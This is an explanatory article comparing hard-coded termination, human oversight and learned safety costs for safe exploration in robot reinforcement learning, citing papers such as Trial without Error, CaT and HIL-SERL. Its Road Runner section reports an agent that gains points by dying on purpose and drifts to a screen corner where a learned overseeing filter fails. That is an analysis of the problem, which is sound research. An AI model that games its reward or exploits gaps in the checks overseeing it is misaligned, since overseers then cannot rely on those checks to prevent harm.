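# Learned safety costs in place of hard-coded termination and human intervention in reinforcement learning

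## Why an exploring agent has to be stopped

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and fit parts together, and on a physical machine the errors can break things. To prevent this, a designer writes rules that end an attempt when the robot crosses some limit, or a person stands by to stop it. The alternative is a safety cost, a number that the training program assigns to unsafe behaviour at each step and keeps separate from the reward. An agent that learns to predict this cost can avoid harm before it happens.

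### Learning by trial and error

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. For a robot arm, this might be two camera images plus the position and speed of the gripper. The agent picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to some ending. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

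Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The simplest methods are to pick an action at random now and then, or to add random noise to every motor command. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), Puze Liu and three fellow researchers warn that random exploration may violate a robot's constraints, and that on real platforms such violations often end in a major system failure. Removing the noise would not fully solve the problem, because the policy itself is poor early in training.

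The reward may carry no information about damage. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Franka arm, a common research robot, that learns to pick up a block. The arm receives a reward only when the gripper has closed on the block, held it for at least three steps without slipping and lifted it two centimetres. It receives nothing whether it drives the gripper into the table or hovers harmlessly above it, so the reward alone gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. A designer can subtract a penalty for crashes, but then someone has to decide how large that penalty should be relative to the reward for picking up a block.

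Even a well-chosen penalty has no effect until the agent incurs it. An agent of this plain sort revises its estimates from what has happened to it, and about a state it has never visited it has only a guess. It learns to avoid the table by hitting the table. (Whether demonstrations, simulators or human labels can spare it the first collision is a disputed question, and a later section takes it up.)

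Small risks add up quickly when an agent explores. Suppose each step carries an independent 0.001 chance of a damaging action. Over 10,000 steps, which take less than 17 minutes at ten actions a second, the expected number of damaging actions is 10, and the chance of none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. To have a 99 per cent chance of none, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

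The assumed rate is plausible. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a Franka arm to plug in a USB connector while avoiding parts of a motherboard and excessive contact forces. One of their comparison systems was SERL, an existing software package for training on real robots, which has no safety layer to check its actions. Even with 50 successful demonstrations to learn from, it averaged 56 unsafe events per three-hour training session. The arm acted ten times a second, so a session held at most 108,000 actions, and the rate was at least 0.0005 per action. Real failures probably come in clusters, which would make a run without failures more likely than the independence assumption implies but would not change the expected number of failures.

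Shithil and Liu reduced the number of unsafe events to 15 with their own learned safety layer. This is a large improvement, but they do not guarantee zero violations.

### What a stop is for

Stopping an exploring agent serves several purposes. They are worth distinguishing because a method that achieves one may not achieve the others.

The most obvious reason to stop an agent is to prevent damage, so the stop has to come early enough and must not cause harm itself. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot arm on a fixed base. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes an arm with a physical button that disconnects the power, an automatic stop on excessive force, and a voice command, "meomchwo", for when the operator's hands are full. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall. A humanoid's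 emergency stop therefore needs its own controller to keep the robot balanced and bring it to a stable posture. This does not work from every state, and *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats the set of states from which it does work as something to be learned.

Stopping an agent also keeps it from collecting useless data. *RDGen* (2026) trains a robot arm in simulation, where no hardware can break, and ends an episode when the arm makes unsafe contact with the table, displaces the target object or repeatedly receives commands that its joints cannot carry out. The stated purpose is efficiency, because a robot in an invalid or unrecoverable state would otherwise fill the training data with long stretches from which there is little to learn.

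A reset returns the agent and its surroundings to a starting state. When an episode of the block-picking task ends, the Franka arm opens its gripper and returns to its home position by itself, and a person puts the block back. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) automated this last step too, using coding agents to write programs that restore the scene. Most reinforcement learning assumes that resets are available at any time, but *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) observes that resets are impractical or impossible for many real-world tasks.

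Even if a learned safety cost worked perfectly and the robot never damaged anything, someone would still have to put the block back after every successful grasp, and an arm stuck in a harmless corner would still lose hours of training time.

### Written limits and a hand on the button

In practice, laboratories usually combine hard-coded limits with human supervision. For example, in *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) ran a fleet of 53 robots at Google DeepMind, which gathered 77,000 episodes in four office buildings over seven months. Each robot had a bounding box that marked the region it should stay in, and it paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold. A person could also disengage any robot immediately with a physical emergency-stop button, and unless barriers closed off the workspace, at least one person had to keep all the robots in line of sight. One supervisor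 watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Ahn and colleagues describe many of these controls as standard practice in robot learning.

It makes sense to use both a force threshold and a human supervisor. The threshold works at every moment and doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it covers only force. The supervisor can stop the agent for hazards that nobody thought to measure.

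These robots were collecting data, mostly under a scripted policy, rather than exploring in the sense described above. People intervene in much the same way when a robot learns as it acts. In *PAKT* (2026), an operator watches a real robot during reinforcement learning, holds down a button to pause the policy, and guides the arm by hand before letting the robot continue. A human can also intervene without ending the episode by blocking single actions, as an overseer did in an experiment on Atari games.

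Some laboratories run robots unattended. At the eight robot stations of Xiao and colleagues, leaving the permitted region counts as a failed attempt and triggers an automatic reset, and grip force is capped so that a bad contact causes a stall. But researchers who propose learned safety methods do not generally claim that these make the outer layers of protection redundant. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a recovery controller to reduce falls during training, so far only in simulation, and lists hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision and emergency stops among the things it does not replace.

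### Termination, truncation and reset

An episode can end by termination or truncation, and the learning algorithm treats the two differently. After termination, such as when a robot falls or finishes its task, the algorithm counts no future reward. Truncation happens when a time limit ends an episode that could have continued, so the algorithm still estimates the reward the robot would have received. The environment usually resets in both cases, but the reset is a separate event and does not affect these calculations.

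The sums run as follows. Many algorithms keep an estimate V of each state's value, meaning the total reward they expect from that state onward, with each further step discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. After every step they move the estimate toward a target. Write r for the reward just received:

- ordinary step, or truncation: target = r + γ × V(next state)
- termination: target = r

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. If it never falls, its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If it reaches the time limit while walking well, the correct target for the last step is still 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Coding the time limit as a termination sets that target to 1, which trains the agent to value walking well at the end of the session hardly more than falling.

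Published descriptions do not always separate termination from truncation. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), an episode "terminates" when 20 seconds have passed or the robot's body touches the ground, and the simulator then places the robot in a random new pose. Strictly, the ground contact is a termination, the 20-second limit is a truncation, and the move to a new pose is a reset. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) explicitly distinguishes failure, which produces a one-bit signal and ends the episode immediately, from running out of time, which does not count as failure.

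How the algorithm treats the end of an episode determines what the agent can learn from a safety limit. Hard-coded termination is a rule, written by the designer, that ends the episode when a stated condition holds. In the block-picking task, the rule ends the episode when the gripper has been outside a fixed box for several consecutive steps, and it adds no penalty. If the algorithm treats this ending as a termination, the agent loses any success it might still have had, and that loss is its only signal to stay inside the box. At the start of training, the agent expects little success, so the loss is close to zero.

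### A budget for harm

Instead of mixing damage into the reward, one can keep a second account. The standard way of doing so is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step t the agent receives a reward r_t and also incurs a safety cost c_t. The problem is to find the policy that will

maximise E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T] subject to E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d

where T is the last step of the episode and E means the average over many episodes under that policy. The number d is the cost budget, the largest expected total safety cost that the constraint allows.

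In the simplest case, the safety cost equals the failure label, which is 1 if the current state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the episode also ends at the first failure, its total cost is either 0 or 1, and the average cost is the probability that an episode contains a failure. A budget of d = 0.01 then permits, on average, one failed episode in a hundred. The designer no longer has to weigh a bent gripper against picked-up blocks, but still has to choose d. The constraint applies to the average cost of the policy that solves the problem, and does not by itself cover the bad policies the agent tries before finding it.

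Discussions of "learning the safety cost" often run together two things that an agent might learn.

One question is what counts as unsafe. Sometimes an instrument supplies the label, so it doesn't have to be learned. Shithil and Liu take their labels from the simulator's records or, on the real robot, from force thresholds, keep-out regions and failure annotations. But no sensor on a typical arm detects a scratched table or a spilled drink. In those cases, a person can judge examples, and a network called a cost model can learn to reproduce the judgements.

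A safety critic is a network that learns what leads to an unsafe state. It takes a state and an action and predicts the future safety cost of taking that action there. Shithil and Liu define this cost as the expected sum of future failure labels, with later ones discounted, if the robot takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. They treat a violation as final, so nothing after it adds to the sum. The predicted cost depends on the policy as well as the action, so the same step toward a ledge is much riskier if the policy will not brake next.

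The cost model and the critic can fail independently. Without a critic, even a perfect cost model detects a broken cup only after it breaks. An excellent critic trained on a bad cost model accurately predicts the wrong thing. SEVI has a critic but no separate cost model, because its labels come ready-made, so success with SEVI is no evidence that a network can learn from people what harm is.

### The ledge

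A toy example illustrates the difference, and later sections use it for calculations. A robot moves toward a ledge. Its state is "far", "near", "on the lip" or "fallen", and it can advance or brake.

| Position | If it advances | If it brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Far | It moves to near | It stops for good |
| Near | It moves onto the lip | It stops for good with probability 0.8 and slides onto the lip with probability 0.2 |
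| On the lip | It falls | It falls |
| Fallen | The episode is over | The episode is over |

Only "fallen" is an unsafe state, so the failure label is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The lip is a point of no return: the robot has not failed yet, but neither action can prevent a fall. A cost model that reproduces the failure label perfectly gives both the lip and "far" a 0. Telling them apart requires a forecast of future failure, which the safety critic provides.

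The timing of the stop matters as much as who or what triggers it. A rule that ends the episode after the robot has fallen gives the algorithm a clean termination and starts a reset, but it doesn't protect the robot. A person who brakes when the robot is already on the lip is also too late. Braking works four times in five at "near" and is certain to work only at "far", but a designer whose task lies close to the ledge will not want the robot to brake every time it is at "far".

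Advocates of hard-coded termination argue that a designer who knows the machine can write down its limits in advance, and that these rules are easy to inspect and work from the first step of training. Advocates of human intervention argue that a person recognises kinds of harm that nobody wrote down, and can prevent them before the agent has learned anything. Advocates of learned safety costs argue that when no rule describes a situation and no person has time to watch it, only a forecast of harm learned from data can turn the agent away early enough.

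## The case for hard-coded termination

Advocates of hard-coded termination argue that ending an episode at the first violation saves the time an agent would have spent exploring forbidden states, and loses nothing of value because a good policy never enters them. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, argue that an agent therefore need not learn how to carry on after a violation. A robot that must never touch lava, for example, does not need to learn how to behave in it. They add that people who meet danger tend to stop at once, and rarely practise behaving safely inside it.

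The rule also simplifies the mathematics. A CMDP needs special algorithms because the agent has to balance reward against a separate safety cost. If violations end the episode, the agent only has to maximise reward, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do.

### From a constrained problem to an ordinary one

Sun and colleagues call the converted problem an early-terminated Markov decision process (ET-MDP). They keep a running total of the safety cost in each episode. While the total stays within the cost budget d, the ET-MDP works like the original CMDP. When the total exceeds d, the agent moves to an extra state, s_e, which it can never leave, and receives a termination reward r_e.

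They prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy in the ET-MDP is also the best policy in the CMDP. A policy that keeps within the budget never reaches s_e, so it earns the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the budget at step h earns its rewards up to step h, plus r_e, so lowering r_e reduces its return. If at least one policy keeps within the budget, the best such policy has the highest return in the ET-MDP once r_e is low enough.

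The proof covers deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. When results are random, the two problems differ. The CMDP budget applies to the average cost over many episodes, so a policy may exceed the budget in some episodes if it stays under it in others, whereas the ET-MDP penalizes every episode that exceeds the budget. The two problems agree again when the budget is zero, because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore means that no episode contains a violation.

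Early termination should also save experience. Suppose that a world has |S| states, that |S_c| of them are forbidden, and that an agent that enters the forbidden region stays there. An agent in the ET-MDP can treat the whole region as a single state. Sun and colleagues measure the saving in regret, the reward an agent forgoes while learning compared with the best policy. They show that the worst-case regret without early termination is larger by a factor of at least

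|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

With 1,000 states, 600 of them forbidden, the factor is 1,000/401, or about 2.5. The ratio compares two different problems, because the worst case for the CMDP is a problem whose constraint is so loose that no policy breaks it. Early termination therefore doesn't necessarily make a given problem 2.5 times easier. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out the further saving from shorter episodes.

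The experiments include a maze with lava, 16 units on a side. The agent starts in the centre and has 32 steps to reach a target. Each step spent at the target earns a reward of 30, and each step elsewhere brings a penalty of 0.1. The agent trained with early termination succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials on an easy maze and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. Two methods that try to solve the CMDP directly succeeded much less often: constrained policy optimisation in 4 trials on the easy maze and none on the hard one, and a Lagrangian method in 3 and 1. TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, succeeded in 2 trials on each maze.

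These scores do not isolate the effect of early termination, because the winning agent also had a memory network. Sun and colleagues added it to address what they call limited state visitation. When touching lava ends the episode, a randomly exploring agent stays close to its starting point and rarely sees the rest of the maze. The memory network gives the policy a summary of the last few states, actions and rewards, which is meant to help the agent apply what it learned near the start to unfamiliar places. With a fixed starting point, the agent with memory did far better than plain TD3.

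Simulated robots that had to hop or walk forward provide a cleaner comparison. Both TD3 and the version with memory learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but neither did without that rule. However, Sun and colleagues call the constraint against falling loose, because a robot on the ground cannot run fast and so even the best unconstrained policy stays upright. The constraint in the lava maze is tight, meaning it changes which route is best.

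They also propose treating every budget as zero, so that the first violation always ends the episode. In a simulated driving task, this gave lower cost and higher reward than letting the agent track its remaining budget. In their counterexample, an agent starts inside a ring of costly ground with a budget for one crossing. With the budget treated as zero, the episode ends when the agent enters the ring, so it never learns what to do outside.

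### When the agent gains by failing

The proof requires r_e to be "low enough", so the designer has to find a value that works. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, to encourage speed, and that reaching a goal 50 steps away gives a reward of 10. Reaching the goal then returns 10 − 50 = −40, while falling at step 3 returns −3 + r_e. If falling simply ends the episode, with r_e = 0, it returns −3, which is far better than reaching the goal. Reaching the goal is better only if r_e is below −37. If the goal is 100 steps away, r_e must be below −87, even though the fall does the same damage.

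Even a correct threshold ensures only that the intended final policy earns a higher return than falling. Before the agent has found the goal, it can only wander or fall. If an episode lasts up to 200 steps, wandering until the end returns −200, while falling at step 3 with r_e = −40 returns −43. Falling is therefore better for the untrained agent, and learning to fall may keep it from ever finding the goal.

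Another remedy is to add a constant to every step's reward, so that staying alive is rewarded. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) shows that under termination such a constant acts exactly as a bonus for the probability of surviving. In the example, adding 1 per step makes the goal worth 10 and an early fall worth 0, which removes the incentive to fall but also the incentive to hurry. Adding 2 makes the goal worth 60 and 200 steps of wandering worth 200, so the agent avoids the goal.

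Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to calculate a sufficient penalty. They study tasks that end either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. Let R_max and R_min be the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, and let D be the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that eventually ends it. A reckless policy can out-earn a safer one by at most (R_max − R_min) × D along the way, so the penalty has to outweigh this gain. The reckless agent, however, pays the penalty only as often as its recklessness causes an extra failure. Write C for the smallest difference that the choice between two policies can make to the chance of ending safely. In a deterministic world C is 1, and it shrinks toward 0 as the agent's actions lose their influence. The best policy then minimises the probability of failure if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below

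(R_min − R_max) × D / C

(or below R_min, if that is lower).

In the 50-step example, with R_min = −1, R_max = 10, C = 1 and no route longer than 50 steps, the formula gives −550, which is sufficient but far more than the task needs. A penalty of 100 already makes the goal the better choice here, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that any penalty milder than the formula's makes the best policy unsafe cannot be literally true. In their gridworld experiments, larger penalties lengthened training. Sun and colleagues found that lower values of r_e produced more timid agents, which incurred less cost and earned less reward.

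Calculating D and C exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves. The practical version of ROSARL instead sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. No human has to tune this penalty, but in an environment with chance events it grows as the agent enters unsafe states, so the agent learns it partly by failing. The method also covers only unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby.

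A delay between the mistake and the failure raises the required penalty further. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models an unsafe state as one that the agent can never leave and that charges it a penalty K at every step from then on. Suppose that a mistake leads to failure within H steps. At best, the agent earns the top reward r_max for H steps and pays K forever after. A safe agent earns at least the bottom reward r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted sums, the mistake is always the worse choice if

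K > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K has to exceed 0.01 if failure follows one step after the mistake, and 1.73 if it follows after 100 steps. The designer therefore needs to know how many steps can pass between the mistake that makes failure unavoidable and the failure itself.

### Losing part of the future

A rule that cuts off all reward at the first violation may leave an untrained agent with nothing to learn from. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *CaT* when training Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, to respect more than 60 constraint terms covering joint torque, foot impact, collisions and walking style. A baseline modelled on the ET-MDP, which cut off the reward at any violation, scored 0 in simulation. They suggest this happened because an untrained robot always violates at least one constraint.

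Their own method, Constraints as Terminations, makes the loss proportional to the violation. At each step the training program calculates a termination probability δ:

δ = the largest, over all constraints i, of p_i × min(v_i / m_i, 1)

Here v_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it stays within it. The scale m_i is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and p_i is the highest probability the designer allows for it. The program then scales down both the present reward and the expected future:

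target = (1 − δ) × (r + γ × V(next state))

In the earlier example, the walking robot's correct target was 100. If the robot applies 3.6 newton-metres of torque when its limit is 3, it exceeds the limit by 0.6. With p = 0.25 and a recent maximum excess of 1.2, δ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, and the target falls to 87.5. An excess of only 0.1 would leave the target at about 97.9. The agent can therefore distinguish a slight violation from a serious one and learn to return to the permitted range, which it cannot do under an all-or-nothing rule.

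When δ rises, the simulator lets the robot keep walking instead of moving it back to the start, so the robot gathers experience of recovering. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for knee and body collisions and for foot impact, and increased it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for all other constraints. When they set p to 1 for all constraints, the score was again 0.

On flat ground in simulation, the method earned an average total reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. N-P3O, a competing constrained method, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time. The researchers also put the trained policies on the real Solo-12 and sent it over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts on average and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. It climbed the stairs head-on in every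 attempt, but sideways in 42.5 per cent.

These are good results for a finished policy, but they do not show that the method makes learning safe on hardware. All the training was in simulation, where thousands of robots could exceed their limits without breaking anything. A physical robot trained this way would carry out each violation in full while the program reduced its future reward.

Later users have found weaknesses in the formula. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that δ depends only on the single worst violation, so breaking five limits at once raises it no more than breaking the worst of them alone. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling*, found a problem with the scale m_i. They trained a simulated spacecraft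 to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it and stop its rotation. If one phase produces violations of 100 units and another calls for precision to within 2, the 100 sets the scale, and an excess of 2 barely raises δ. The researchers therefore split each affected constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The policy succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials, but the designer must know where the phases begin and how much precision each one needs.

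Milosevic and colleagues analyse a general version of graded termination and conclude that it constrains a probability of survival rather than setting a cost budget. After several violations, an episode has lost most of its weight in the calculation, so further violations make little difference. They show that the probability of survival can stay the same while the total safety cost grows without limit. This may be acceptable for a torque limit, since each excess matters mainly when it happens, but the approach is much less suitable for a quantity such as total radiation exposure. Their method also offers no hard guarantee about any single action.

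### Fixed limits on unattended robots

Solo-12 learned in simulation, but Xiao and colleagues let policies improve on real robot arms with nobody standing by. Their fixed limits end an attempt and trigger the reset, but leave each arm enough room to do its task. Coding agents build the limits, the success checks and the reset routines with feedback from people. The routines are then fixed, and the agents that improve the policy cannot alter them.

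As well as clearing up, the reset can place the robot at the start of the hardest phase, for example with a pin already held above its hole. This partly addresses the limited-visitation problem, because a program can put the robot in useful states that it would seldom reach by exploring from one fixed start.

One robot took more than an hour and a half to learn to insert pins into 4-millimetre holes with near-perfect success. Eight robots working in parallel took about 40 minutes. An attempt counted as a success if any of up to eight tries worked. The experiments measured success, time and resource use, so they cannot show how much damage the limits prevented. They do show that physical robots can learn quickly under fixed rules and automatic resets. The setting is favourable because the arms are bolted down, the workspace is known in advance, and a capped grip force makes most bad contacts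 harmless, so the limits can be set well short of real damage.

### Where to draw the line

In the ledge example, where damage lies closer, rules on "fallen" and "the lip" act too late to save the robot, but a rule on "near" that also applies the brake saves it four times in five. If the agent needs 20 terminated episodes to learn to stop at "far", the robot would fall 20 times under the rule on "fallen" and about 4 times under the rule on "near".

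That is a large saving, and it needs no learned forecast of harm. But the designer must know that "near" is the last place where braking helps. If the floor is wet and the brake works only half the time, the same rule results in 10 falls, and the designer can't see the change from the rule itself. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes this difficulty more generally. It proves that any sufficiently large penalty for failure yields controllers that are both safe and optimal, but a large enough penalty can be hard to find because designers rarely know accurately which states still allow failure to be avoided.

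Advocates can reply that a designer who is unsure of the boundary should draw it conservatively. A rule that brakes at "far" prevents every fall, even on a wet floor, but the robot can then no longer do anything near the ledge. Applying constraints too broadly also limited the Solo-12 robot. Chane-Sane and colleagues normally enforced its walking-style constraints, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. When they enforced them everywhere, success on the obstacles fell from 79.4 to 34.4 per cent, because a robot can't climb a platform without tilting.

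Graded termination is a compromise. The designer could set δ to 0 at "far", 0.25 at "near" and 1 on the lip, which discourages the agent from approaching the ledge without forbidding it. For torque, the designer can base the grading on a sensor reading. At the ledge, someone has to know that "near" is dangerous even though nothing has gone wrong there yet, and choose a number for how dangerous it is.

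Hard-coded termination gives the agent some foresight, even if the only termination rule applies to "fallen". The agent's value estimate V accounts for the reward that a future termination would cut off, so after enough falls V drops at the lip and then at "near". But V combines the danger of a state with the reward available there. A low value at "near" may mean that a fall is likely or only that there is little reward to earn, so neither an engineer nor an action filter can determine from V alone when to stop the robot.

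## The case for human intervention

A person standing beside the robot at the ledge can see that the floor is wet and brake at "far", while a fixed rule would still brake at "near". Advocates of human intervention value this ability to respond, from the first step of training, to dangers that no one specified in advance.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, an agent learning to drive may go too slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. The overseer draws this distinction case by case, so nobody has to turn it into a formula. The paper argues that hand-written rules cannot cover domains where accidents are diverse.

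### Blocking, then imitating the blocker

In their scheme, the overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action before the game carries it out. If the action is unacceptable, the overseer substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The program stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer blocked the action.

After 4.5 hours, Saunders and colleagues paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to reproduce the overseer's decisions. It scores each proposed action and blocks any that score above a threshold. A very low threshold blocks many harmless actions, so the researchers can start there and raise it until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of training and stayed active throughout. It is in effect an action filter with a risk threshold ε. Like a cost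 model, it learns from human judgements, but it classifies actions rather than states.

The researchers tested the scheme on three Atari games:

| Game | Catastrophe | What the Blocker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | Sends "up" instead | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Removes "fire" from the action | No catastrophes |
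| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Makes the agent choose again | Deaths per frame fall from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the agent died 5,000 times per million frames without oversight and 100 times with it. In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped agents it had not been trained on, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

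These results are good evidence that a network can take over simple blocking decisions from a person. They provide little evidence about whether people recognise unlisted dangers, because the two overseers were among the researchers, who had chosen the catastrophes in advance. The Pong rule is also simple enough for a programmer to write in one line.

All three catastrophes are also locally avoidable, Saunders and colleagues' term for those that a correction just beforehand can prevent. Losing a point in Pong often isn't, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who waits for visible trouble would then intervene too late.

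### The top right corner

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of level 1, where it scores higher than on the unfamiliar level 2. Reinforcement learning agents often discover this trick, and the Blocker was supposed to prevent it.

An early version of the Blocker worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent began to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues suspect the Blocker failed there because the position looks unlike the others.

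Random exploration occasionally produced a death that the Blocker missed. The death earned points, so ordinary learning made such deaths more frequent, without the agent needing to know that the Blocker existed. A filter's mistakes therefore matter more than its error rate on the overseer's data suggests, because training leads the agent toward any mistake that increases its reward.

To repair the Blocker, the researchers went through its 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The human labels were evidently part of the problem, but the researchers discovered this only after the deaths.

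### A penalty without a block

Saunders and colleagues also trained a comparison agent. The overseer blocked its catastrophic actions at first, but later the agent only received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the maximum reward for an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never increase the agent's total reward. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games.

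The researchers suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as new training changes its weights. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of it but keeps training on the rest of the game. To test this in Pong, they counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker protected it. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it sampled its actions at random or always took the most probable one.

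| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among actions | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Forgetting is a good explanation, although other kinds of instability during training could also produce this pattern.

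The result is evidence against relying only on a penalty mixed into the reward, but it does not show that every learned safety cost will fail this way. A separate safety critic can keep old failures in its training data, or stop learning once it is accurate enough. The Blocker is also a learned estimate of danger, and it worked in Pong partly because it stayed fixed while the agent changed. The Space Invaders comparison is even weaker evidence, because the algorithm there reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so no single penalty could outweigh an episode's points.

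### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time, C, with a simple product:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Collecting the examples took this little human time because an untrained agent constantly tries to do the wrong thing. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, after 200,000 frames, ρ rose to about 100,000, so the overseer would have to wait longer for each example. If the agent had avoided the zone this well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

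Places that the agent rarely reaches also increase the human time needed. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that contains a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time at a year or more and conclude that their implementation would not scale even to other Atari games.

One remedy is to look for dangers deliberately. In Space Invaders, the agent learned not to shoot the left-hand barrier and then stayed to the left of it, so the overseer saw no examples of it shooting the other two. The researchers estimated that waiting for such examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right. This worked because they already knew where the other barriers were.

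Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, had an instructor produce dangerous examples in a car-racing game by alternating between normal driving and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. A network learned to separate safe from unsafe states. Whenever it classified a state as unsafe during reinforcement learning, a policy trained to imitate a human driver took over. In the last stage of training, this system averaged 23.3 accidents per 15,000 frames, compared with 44.5 for an agent that started from the same imitation policy but had no safety network. Collecting examples this way is quick, but doing it in a real car would require the instructor to drive off the road.

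Another remedy is to ask the person only when the agent is near danger or in unfamiliar territory. An action that leads somewhere new could even wait until someone has checked it, if the environment allows the pause. But Saunders and colleagues point out that the program that decides when to ask must then catch every new kind of catastrophe itself. (The theory of asking for help belongs with the question of whether something must fail before the safety cost can be learned.)

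### Corrections as training data

When a person blocks an action, the agent learns only that the action was wrong. On robots, the operator usually takes the controls and demonstrates a better action, which gives the agent much more information. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version of this for a simulated drone that learns to land on a platform. The person first demonstrates the task, and the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. Then the policy flies while the person watches. The person can take control by holding down a trigger on the joystick, and the program adds each state and human action to the training data and updates the policy.

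Human interventions provide data from states where the policy goes wrong, which a skilled pilot's own flights rarely include. Goecks and colleagues found that, for the same amount of human interaction, demonstrations followed by interventions produced better landings than demonstrations alone and needed 32 per cent less data on average.

An agent that only imitates has trouble surpassing its teacher. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore used the corrections for reinforcement learning on real robot arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, adds live corrections to SERL, the package that Shithil and Liu used for comparison. The operator first collects examples of success and failure to train a classifier, which later supplies the reward, and then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises on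 its own while the operator watches and can take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves the arm in three dimensions.

The program keeps demonstrations in one data store and the robot's own actions in another, while corrections go into both. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store. If the demonstration store holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 30,000, a corrected step turns up 11 times as often as one of the robot's own, so a few minutes of human control have a large influence on training.

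The robot estimates the value of the human's correction in the same way as the value of its own actions, rather than assuming the correction is right. If the operator takes a roundabout route to the slot, the discount factor lowers that route's value, and the robot can replace it with a shorter one.

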